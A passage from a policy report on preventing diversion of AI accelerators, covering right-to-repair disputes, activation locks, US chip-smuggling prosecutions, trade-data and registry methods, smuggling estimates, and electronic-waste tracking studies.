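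Opponents answered that the equipment is mostly ordinary. Chad MacDonald, who runs a one-person IT company and works for several county jails, told the committee that jails, hospitals and emergency call centres often use the same servers and switches as small offices. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the definition could cover products consumers also buy. MacDonald also argued that waiting days or weeks for an authorised technician could itself be dangerous. Erin Rosa, a security consultant who has found serious flaws in networking hardware, argued that restricting repair makes security less transparent and relies on secrecy that does not work.

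Repairers also pointed out that manufacturers stop supporting equipment long before its owners stop using it. Todd Bone, a consultant on used IT equipment and treasurer of the repair group Repair.org, has more than 35 years' experience servicing government data centres. He testified that the original manufacturers would no longer service many of these sites because they considered the models obsolete, while the Air Force keeps some equipment for over 15 years. Bone and iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* accuse the networking company Cisco of backing the exemption to protect its monopoly on service. The accusation is plausible because Cisco sells repair contracts, but a rule that benefits Cisco could also improve security.

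For AI accelerators, the repair movement has the better argument on manuals and ordinary parts. Firms in Shenzhen already repair H100s without NVIDIA's support, so withholding documents from a workshop in Denver would mainly hurt legal owners. Tools that change a machine's identity, such as those for re-entering a server's serial number, are riskier to release, because a smuggler could use a similar tool for accelerators to give a chip the number of a legitimate one. A sensible rule would let independent workshops have parts and diagnostics but leave re-enrolment to an authority.

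A server that refused to run a salvaged module until an authority approved it could break Colorado's ban on parts pairing. Even if a regulator saw this as a security check, the repairer would face software that prevents a replacement part from working. A federal law requiring the check would normally override a conflicting state law, but NVIDIA could not rely on that protection if it introduced the check voluntarily. Location checks that only report where a chip is would cause less conflict, because they do not stop anyone from installing a part.

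### What happened with locked and blacklisted phones

Nobody has yet tried to lock stolen or smuggled accelerators on a large scale, but phone makers and network operators have done this with handsets for years. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up a locked iPhone without the owner's password. The New York attorney general's office compared police figures for the six months before and after the lock's release. Robberies of iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, while robberies of Samsung phones, which mostly had no such lock at the time, rose in both cities. A general fall in crime is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although some thieves may have switched brands.

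A locked iPhone still contains a screen, a camera and other parts that work in another phone. In April 2024 Apple announced that it would extend Activation Lock to parts, to deter thieves from dismantling stolen phones. This also affected honest repairers, who often take parts from used devices to cut waste and stay competitive, according to iFixit. Apple said it would let them pair genuine used parts with the iPhone 15 and later models, but it continued to block some functions of parts made by other companies.

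A lock on accelerators might deter thieves better than a phone lock does, because most of an accelerator's value is in a single package that holds the die and its memory. If the lock were in the die, a thief who dismantled a stolen H100 could sell only the cheap board components. If the lock were elsewhere on the board, a shop that could move the die to another board would have a working chip with no lock.

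Blacklists have a different weakness, which is that they work only on networks that check them. Operators block stolen phones by their IMEI, a number that identifies each phone to a network, but phones blocked in Britain keep their value abroad. In October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. A blacklist of smuggled accelerators would be even less effective, because a phone has to connect to a network to be of much use, whereas a data centre can run its chips without contacting anyone who keeps such a list.

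Locks also block the resale of phones that nobody stole. Between 2015 and 2018, a Colorado recycler called the Wireless Alliance received tens of thousands of working iPhones that it could not resell because their owners had given them away without switching off the lock. If accelerators had similar locks, cloud companies would have to release each one when they sold it, and a bankrupt company might have no staff left to do so. If the seller of the 9,600 A100s on eBay failed to unlock 1% of them, the buyer would receive 96 chips that did not work.

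## Court cases and trade statistics on diverted chips

Police figures on stolen iPhones made it possible to judge how well Apple's lock worked. The nearest equivalent for smuggled accelerators is a handful of US prosecutions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists five that involve NVIDIA equipment. Two men and one company have pleaded guilty. The prosecutors' other allegations have not yet been tested in court.

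### What defendants have admitted

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. KEDT (2025) reported that the local prosecutor called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News, and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

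The $160 million total includes failed attempts at diversion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a figure from the plea deal of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At about $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $53 million, a third of the total.

The other guilty plea is part of a much larger case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, the figure often quoted for the case. The indictment alleges that most of those servers went to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly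 went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. An inquiry led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The inquiry's announcement did not mention that Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July, or that a US grand jury had subpoenaed the company.

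### Cases that rest on charges

Prosecutors charged two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in connection with the Hao Global investigation. A Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the goods. In May 2025 a logistics company told agents about pallets in its New Jersey warehouse, and an undercover agent then saw workers relabelling NVIDIA baseboards there. The Bureau of Industry and Security detained about $30 million of equipment, including 91 baseboards with eight H200s each and 20 with eight A100s each. Those baseboards alone total about 12.3 million TPP, slightly more than the US threshold for a data centre that serves restricted customers.

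In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, did no real estate business. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

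The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English used a Thai company's name to order 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and tried again with another Thai company in April 2024. Neither purchase went through. Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

In the latest case, Greg Lui, who owns the Californian company EarthMade Computer, was arrested on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses Lui of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, names the countries as Malaysia and Singapore and reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million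 from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

Some press totals combine these cases. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The total appears to come from four of the announcements:

$160m + $510m + $300m + $3.89m ≈ $974m

The first figure includes attempted exports, the second and third are allegations, and the last is the money Janford's alleged conspirators received from China. The sum is therefore a poor measure of what reached China.

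### Where control failed

| Case | New or used | Handover that failed | What exposed it | Check most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (guilty pleas) | Probably new | Sale by a US supplier to Hao Global | Not stated | KYC, including the source of the money |
| Yuan and Gong (charges) | Not stated; a mix of old and recent models | Sales to straw buyers, then export under false labels | Logistics company's information and an undercover agent | Attestation of a few units before export |
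| Supermicro (one guilty plea, two defendants awaiting trial) | New | Intermediary's shipments to China | Not stated; cameras later recorded the staging of replicas | Attestation during the audit |
| Janford Realtor (charges) | Not stated; the exported chips were A100s | Sale by an Alabama supplier, whose owner is a defendant | Not stated | Registry with inspections |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (charges) | New | None; the sales fell through | Checks by the seller and the chipmaker | KYC, which worked |
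| Lui (charges) | Probably new | Sale to EarthMade, then export to false end users | Not stated | KYC, or a registry that contacted the named end users |

The Zheng case is the best evidence for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. English had signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and had paid more than $20 million towards the order. But the seller became suspicious when English asked it to copy Zheng, whose company was in China, on emails that included nobody from the Thai buyer. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. According to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint, NVIDIA and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement.

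Supermicro's compliance team therefore seems to have helped stop outsiders in early 2024. But it apparently did not detect a scheme allegedly run partly by one of the company's own directors, according to a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026), who called the scheme sophisticated. Customer checks depend on honest staff, and a senior salesperson who wants a deal approved can help the customer supply the right documents. An earlier Supermicro inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time.

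In most of these cases, a registry would have recorded the false buyers as genuine owners, so it would have been useful only if someone had then checked the stock. A few checks can be enough when much of the stock is missing. If half of the servers had left the intermediary's warehouse, five random checks would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one missing. The alleged conspirators prepared for such a check by putting thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouse. An auditor could have exposed the replicas within an hour by switching on a few machines and testing whether their GPUs could sign a cryptographic challenge.

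Attestation would also have exposed the relabelling in New Jersey, but customs officers would have needed a reason to open the boxes and a server to plug the baseboards into. Remote location checks would have required neither. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly left in a few weeks would have held about 16,000 GPUs, at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the case. If the intermediary had been required to keep its chips connected, it would have had difficulty explaining that many disconnecting at once as breakdowns.

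The New Jersey case also shows how quickly people can take an inventory. The alleged smugglers believed that the undercover agent had stolen their goods and offered $1 million to get them back, but insisted on inspecting them first. Six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against a list of 179 items in a day. That is about 30 items each, which suggests that auditors could count a warehouse cheaply if they had a reliable list. (Confirming that each item works would take longer.)

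### New goods or retired equipment

Most of the goods in the court record were probably new. The Supermicro and Zheng orders went to a manufacturer. Fox describes a Houston company, apparently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a large American technology company and collected one consignment from its distribution centre. One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers at a total of $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each held eight GPUs, that is about $35,000 per GPU, the price of a new H100 at the time.

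Epoch AI's wider list, which adds press reports, shows the same pattern. Of the about 157,000 chips it lists as allegedly diverted in 2024 and 2025, only 466 are identified as A100s. About half of the chips in the Supermicro case were B200s, which had only just come onto the market.

Two cases may be exceptions. Janford's 400 A100s left the United States more than four years after NVIDIA released that model. In the New Jersey case, inspectors listed loose A100 modules and motherboards as well as complete servers, which looks more like a used-equipment dealer's stock than a factory order. But the goods in both cases could also have been unsold new stock, and neither set of charges describes them as used.

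Five prosecutions are too few to rule out a large trade in used chips. Even if all five involved only new goods, and prosecutors had picked them at random, the share of smuggling cases that involve used equipment could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

Few first owners had finished using their H100s by 2025, so smugglers mostly had to buy new ones. The court cases and trade statistics are therefore better evidence of recent smuggling than of what will happen when large fleets retire.

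The age of a chip also matters less than how many times it has changed hands. Faisal observes that in each of the four cases, suppliers sold the chips legally and the diversion happened further down the supply chain. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into American companies with Chinese owners, some of which leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Those chips may be only months old at their second sale, so a control limited to retired equipment would miss them, along with most of the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Restricting only the first sale would not cover resales of either new chips or ten-year-old servers.

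### Seizures in Malaysia

On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at the country's main airport. The shipment was worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). It was travelling between two Asian countries under a false description and without the permit Malaysia has required since 2025. Customs officials linked it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when they seized 72 servers.

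Officials did not say whether the servers were new. Their value, about $407,000 each, is more than twice what a used eight-GPU H100 server cost in the United States in early 2026, so they were probably newer models. But smuggled goods often sell at a premium, and it is unclear how customs valued these servers.

Officers exposed this shipment without a chip registry, by inspecting it and seeing that the contents did not match the declaration. The permit rule gave them a reason to hold the goods even though neither the sender nor the recipient was in Malaysia. Pacific Forum reports that Singapore police also acted against this trade, arresting three men in February 2025 over servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

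### What trade records can reveal

One way to look for shipments that no officer opened is to compare two governments' statistics on the same trade. In a hypothetical case, China might record $4 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia records only $1 billion of server exports to China.

The method, known as mirror statistics, relies on two governments recording the same shipment independently. Smuggling can make their records diverge because the exporter has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs, while the importer has little reason to mislead Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China. A shipment like the one seized in October would have left Malaysia declared as electrical components, or without any entry in Malaysia's export figures, and might then have been declared in China as servers.

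Gaps like this also have innocent explanations:

- Countries usually value imports with freight and insurance and exports without them. This commonly adds up to about 10%, which would raise Malaysia's $1 billion to only $1.1 billion.
- Importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong could count as a Malaysian import in China but not as a Malaysian export to China.
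- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in a country's export figures at all.
- One customs service may classify a machine as a server and the other as computer parts.
- A shipment may leave in one year and arrive in the next, although this matters little over a two-year period.

The second and third explanations could account for much of such a gap, because Malaysia has a large electronics industry and its ports handle much transit trade. Many servers also contain no AI chips. The average price per server would help distinguish between the explanations, because an ordinary server costs a small fraction of what a server with eight H100s costs. If the unexplained imports averaged several hundred thousand dollars per server, smuggling would be the most likely cause.

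If a gap did consist entirely of smuggled AI servers, every $1 billion of it would represent roughly:

$1 billion ÷ $31,250 per GPU = 32,000 GPUs

The price is the average from the Supermicro case. Any lawful servers in the gap would lower the result.

Figures for shipments into Malaysia are much weaker evidence of diversion than a gap between two countries' records, because a country building data centres would import many GPUs even if none left. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025, raising alarm* cites Taiwanese data showing $2.74 billion of GPUs entering Malaysia in April 2025.

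Comparing one company's imports with its stock is more informative. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. NVIDIA counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. This comparison applies the stock accounting in the registry proposals to press reports and customs data, and it leaves about 50,000 GPUs unexplained. Some may have been in transit, in storage or lawfully resold, so Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China.

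C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade data for 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 each, the price of a single server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

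### Estimates of the total

Three groups have estimated how many chips smugglers took to China. Epoch AI sets its own figures beside those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

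The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models.

Epoch AI approached the question from both ends of the route. Its first calculation starts with known allegations of diversion, worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. A simplified version shows how much depends on that share. Suppose three-quarters of the chips in the Supermicro case and half of Megaspeed's missing ones reached China, as did all those in the smaller cases, and that 80% of this reporting is accurate:

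(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

if 80% comes to light: 153,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000

if 25% comes to light: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

if 10% comes to light: 153,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1.5 million

Epoch AI's central assumption is a detection rate of 25%, based partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for diverted chips, so this guess accounts for most of the width of the final range.

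The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, based on press investigations of the black market. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one seller described an order for 2,000. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives some 120,000 chips. The low figures give about 8,000 chips and the high figures 1.8 million.

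Sales in 2025 were probably larger. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July, when the United States was also blocking the H20, a slower chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. None of these investigations includes a count of used chips, although sellers who handle a few dozen chips a month could easily be selling used ones.

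The two calculations give central figures of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their overlap is only weak evidence that they are right, because both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong. The firmest conclusion is that smuggling has been substantial. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would fill several of the largest AI data centres of 2024, and its central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

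### NVIDIA's position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Hsu has since admitted to smuggling that continued until that month, so the statement was wrong, whether or not Huang knew it. Patel reports that NVIDIA has more recently said it complies with export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels.

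NVIDIA can see little of what happens to a server on its third owner, but it can see more of what large first customers do. It counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large that NVIDIA staff had to inspect the installation. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in NVIDIA's due diligence. NVIDIA's new requirement that foreign AI cloud companies run Fleet Intelligence also implies that it can see more than it used to.

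### What court records leave out

Court cases cover only detected smuggling, and prosecutors have good reason to choose large cases. The smallest of the five involved $3.89 million in payments, nearly 15 times the value of an average shipment in the C4ADS data. The court record would look much the same even if smugglers moved most chips one server at a time. Cases are also more likely to reach court if they have American defendants or evidence in the United States. A sale of used chips between two Malaysian companies, followed by a flight to Shenzhen, might involve neither.

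Limited resources further narrow the selection of cases. The New Jersey investigation, which concerned goods worth $30 million, involved agents from three agencies and an undercover operation lasting more than two weeks. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices the trade, has a budget that is a fraction of the money involved. The $450 million requested for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027 is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025, which was $510 million.

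Even the public cases are incompletely documented. Most of the announcements do not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme, so it is hard to judge which checks deserve more money. KEDT found that many records in Hsu's case were still inaccessible after the court unsealed others. Guilty pleas establish only what the defendant admits, and prosecutors often do not have to present the rest of their evidence in public.

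Cases can also take years to appear. Zheng and the other two defendants allegedly began conspiring in May 2023, but prosecutors did not charge them until March 2026. At that pace, the first cases about accelerators that cloud companies are retiring today would reach the courts in late 2029, by which time much larger fleets will be on the second-hand market.

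## Tracking studies of electronic waste and surplus equipment

No published study appears to have tracked where a batch of retired accelerators went. The closest evidence comes from other equipment that owners threw away or sold as surplus. Campaigners have hidden GPS trackers in old monitors, a Senate committee has traced counterfeit military parts back to scrap, and government investigators have bought sensitive defence equipment while posing as ordinary customers. How far these cases apply to accelerators depends partly on what normally happens to retired servers.

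### From the rack to the smelter

Linda Li of the disposal firm Re-Teck told Resource Recycling (2026) that most large cloud companies replace their main servers every three to five years. She expects the first large group of GPU servers to be retired in stages between 2026 and 2029.

The owner first wipes the drives or removes them for shredding. A disposal company then takes the servers apart, tests and grades the components, and sells those that work. Li calls shredding "a last resort", since a GPU is worth far more as a working part than as metal. Recyclers take what nobody will buy, separate the steel and aluminium, often by shredding the equipment first, and send the circuit boards to a smelter that recovers copper, gold and other metals. They send some boards whole, occasionally to a smelter in another country, so a module that its owner has written off may still be intact.

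Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Waste-Bench* that most of the parts data centres retire are still usable. But *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports that some operators destroy servers they could have refurbished because they worry about data security. Those worries apply mainly to drives, because an accelerator's fast memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An owner can therefore shred the drives and still sell the GPUs safely.

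### What a certificate of destruction proves

When a disposal company destroys equipment, it usually gives the customer a certificate of destruction. A good certificate lists the serial number of every item, the date, place and method of destruction, and the name of the person responsible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a similar record for each storage device that an organisation wipes or destroys. But its guidance is about protecting data, so a certificate that follows it may list every drive in a server but not the GPUs. Some certificates give only a weight, such as two tonnes of circuit boards, and so don't identify individual chips.

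A certificate is the disposal company's own statement, and in the United States no government office routinely checks it. The customer may send a witness. Private auditors also visit companies certified under industry standards such as R2v3 and e-Stewards, but they examine procedures and a sample of records, and do not see most of the equipment being shredded.

Customers don't always monitor the disposal of their equipment closely either. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined a Morgan Stanley business $35 million for hiring a moving company with no experience of data destruction to retire thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold equipment to another firm, and some of it ended up on an internet auction site with Morgan Stanley customers' data still on it. Morgan Stanley never recovered most of the devices.

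Writing a chip off the registry would need stronger evidence than this. A witness could have a working chip sign a fresh challenge and then watch it being shredded. A broken chip can't sign, so the witness would have to check the label and confirm that the processor was still on the board.

Photographs would be a poor substitute for a witness. Disposal companies already use image recognition to sort equipment, and Lobandi and colleagues tested how well it works on data-centre parts. One of their models correctly identified the type of part in 64.3% of test photographs, but in only 42.1% of those from marketplaces and auctions, which most resemble hardware leaving service. Two people looking at the same photograph agreed on the type 74% of the time. The printed part number is often enough to determine the type, but it identifies a product model rather than an individual unit.

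### What Google and Microsoft publish

Google tries to reuse or resell retired parts before recycling them. In 2025 it harvested more than 7.5 million components from its data centres and resold 2.6 million, according to *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026). Google has resold more than 54 million components since 2015.

Google's figures leave it unclear whether reuse is growing. For 2024, Google reported about 8.8 million components reused or resold, including over 3 million hard drives. For 2025, it reported 7.5 million parts, which it describes as being for internal reuse, and 2.6 million resold parts. The total rose to 10.1 million if the two 2025 figures are separate, but fell to 7.5 million if the first includes the second.

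Microsoft aimed to reuse or recycle 90% of its cloud servers and components by 2025 and reached 90.9% in 2024, according to *Circularity in Action* (2025). Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) gives 92% for the following fiscal year. Staff at Microsoft's seven Circular Centers sort and test equipment for reuse, resale or donation to training academies, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). But the percentage combines reuse with recycling, so servers sold to a broker and servers shredded both count toward the target.

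None of these figures separates accelerators from drives, memory and power supplies. Daoud also notes that Google does not report how anyone tracks its components after resale. Yet a company that harvests about 20,000 parts a day must already have a detailed inventory system. Li says that customers increasingly ask disposal companies to track equipment by serial number, so it would probably take a company little extra work to report how many accelerators it resold, scrapped and destroyed.

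### Estimates of the waste

The United Nations' latest Global E-waste Monitor (2024) reports that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, or 7.8 kilograms per person. Official records show that 22.3% of it was properly collected and recycled. The UN expects the total to reach 82 million tonnes in 2030 and the documented share to fall to 20%. The undocumented remainder includes waste that went to landfill or informal workshops, and some that ordinary scrap dealers handled without reporting it.

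AI servers make up a small part of this total, though estimates of their share vary widely. The best-known projection, by a team led by Peng Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. The team converted forecasts of the computing power that generative AI would need into numbers of servers and assumed that each server lasts three years. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024) reports a projected increase from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. The cumulative total would be 1.2 to 5 million tonnes. Reusing parts would reduce this cumulative total by 42%, according to Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis*, and all the measures in the study together would reduce it by up to 86%.

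Export controls could raise total waste by up to 14% if countries that cannot buy the latest chips use larger numbers of less efficient servers instead, according to *Garbage Out*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the study.

Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, criticised the projection for assuming more servers than the industry can build. He based his estimate on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity to package AI chips, and assumed that servers last four to six years. VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026) gives his result as 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes a year by 2030. The 90% reduction in the title of Daoud's *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%* (2026) is correct only for the top of the two ranges, since the reduction at the bottom is about two-thirds.

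In September the Basel Action Network, a Seattle group that campaigns against the export of toxic waste, published a far higher figure in *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026). Most of the difference comes from counting more equipment. The report estimates that servers and racks are only 13% of the mass of a data centre's equipment. It adds cooling, power and network equipment, as well as phones and computers that people replace because of AI.

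| Estimate | What it counts | Waste per year by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Servers needed for generative AI | 0.4–2.5 million tonnes |
| VU Amsterdam | AI servers that the industry can build | 0.13–0.22 million tonnes |
| Basel Action Network | All data-centre equipment and devices AI makes obsolete | 8.6–13.1 million tonnes |

De Vries-Gao's estimate is the most useful for controlling chips, because it starts from the number that factories can package. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If all the waste consisted of such servers, it would contain:

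131,000 ÷ 0.13 × 8 ≈ 8 million GPUs a year

224,800 ÷ 0.13 × 8 ≈ 14 million GPUs a year

This conversion is rough because newer racks have a different weight per GPU, but it still shows why waste statistics can't replace a registry. A one per cent error in the tonnage would leave at least 80,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

### GPS trackers in monitors and printers

The Basel Action Network has tracked discarded equipment by hiding GPS trackers in it. In the United States, it put 205 trackers in printers and monitors and delivered these to recyclers and to Goodwill, a chain of charity shops (Puckett, *The View from BAN*, 2016). MIT Senseable City Lab's *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* reports that 65 of the first 200 left the country. The share exported was 39% for devices given directly to recyclers and 15% for those given to Goodwill, according to WasteInfo's *Companies Caught Exporting E-waste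 Instead of Recycling* (2016).

A later study in ten countries that were then in the European Union found much less. Basel Action Network's *Watchdog Group Uses GPS Trackers to Discover Illegal Electronic Waste Exports* (2019) gives the results, and ERP's *Illegale e-waste exports, the map from Basel Action Network* (2019) lists the devices.

| | United States | Ten EU countries |
|---|---|---|
| Devices tracked | 200 | 314 |
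| Types | Printers and monitors | 198 monitors, 65 desktop computers, 51 printers |
| Delivered to | Recyclers and charity shops | Mostly government-approved collection points |
| Exported | 65 (32.5%) | 19 (6%), of which 11 very likely illegally |
| Destinations | Mostly Asia | Illegal shipments went to Ghana, Hong Kong, Nigeria, Pakistan, Tanzania, Thailand and Ukraine |

The gap is too wide to be chance, but the studies don't show what caused it. European law is stricter, but the group also used different collection points and a different mix of devices.

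Recyclers object mainly to the conclusions people draw about named companies. According to a 2017 trade opinion piece reposted by the recycler CompuCycle, trackers can identify cases worth investigating but cannot prove a recycler's complicity. A recycler may sell a monitor to an American firm that exports it without the recycler's knowledge. Recycling Today reported that Robin Ingenthron of Good Point Recycling in Vermont understands the group's concern but also has reservations about the trackers.

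A tracker can prompt an investigation that finds proof of wrongdoing, even if the tracking data alone does not prove it. After trackers left with the Seattle recycler Total Reclaim turned up in Hong Kong, investigators found that the company had falsified shipping documents. Its two owners pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and each received 28 months in prison. Total Reclaim had been certified under e-Stewards, a standard that the Basel Action Network itself founded.

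Basel Action Network's latest investigation, *Following the Smoke* (2025), combined trackers with shipping records and field visits. It names ten American brokers that appear to have exported more than 10,000 containers of possible electronic waste in about two years, mainly to Malaysia. Exporters may routinely declare such waste as metal or as working electronics. Eight of the ten brokers were certified under R2v3. Because R2v3 competes with the group's e-Stewards certification, the group has an interest in showing that R2v3 fails. The report's wording also leaves open whether particular shipments were illegal.

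### What the trackers imply for accelerators

The export rates for monitors and printers can't be applied to accelerators. An old monitor costs money to recycle properly, so a dishonest recycler profits by getting rid of it cheaply. An accelerator is valuable, which gives its owner more reason to watch what happens to it and a thief more reason to take it, so the rate of leakage could be higher or lower.

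Working accelerators are probably rarely shipped as ordinary scrap, because they are worth too much. The Basel Action Network values its 10,000 containers at just over $1 billion, or about $100,000 per container. A single used server with eight H100s sold for at least $150,000 in early 2026, so nobody would knowingly sell one at scrap prices. But a smuggler could hide servers among scrap shipments. Ninety-five servers, enough to exceed the US threshold for a data centre serving restricted customers, weigh about 12 tonnes. The group estimates that an average container of American electronic waste holds more than 16 tonnes, and that about 2,000 such containers leave the country each month.

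The weakness of certification does carry over to AI accelerators. A cloud company can choose a certified recycler, receive a certificate for every module and still not know where the modules went.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with accelerators. If 5% of modules sent for destruction went astray, the number needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one would be:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 59 modules

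A tracking study that used old A100s at $2,500 each would cost about $150,000 in hardware. The trackers would have to be in the GPU modules, because a tracker in the server's case would stay with the case after someone removed the GPUs. A tracker in a module might stop working once the module was inside a metal server. But if an H100 certified as destroyed later responded to an attestation challenge, that alone would show that the certificate was false.

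### Waste, repairs and used goods under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention is the main treaty on international trade in hazardous waste. Before such waste leaves the country, the exporting country must notify the importing country and any transit countries and get their written consent. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2025 extended this procedure to all electronic waste, including circuit boards that are not hazardous. Member countries generally may not trade these wastes with non-members unless they have a separate agreement.

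The United States has signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it. An American broker who ships scrap boards to Malaysia may therefore break Malaysian law without breaking US law.

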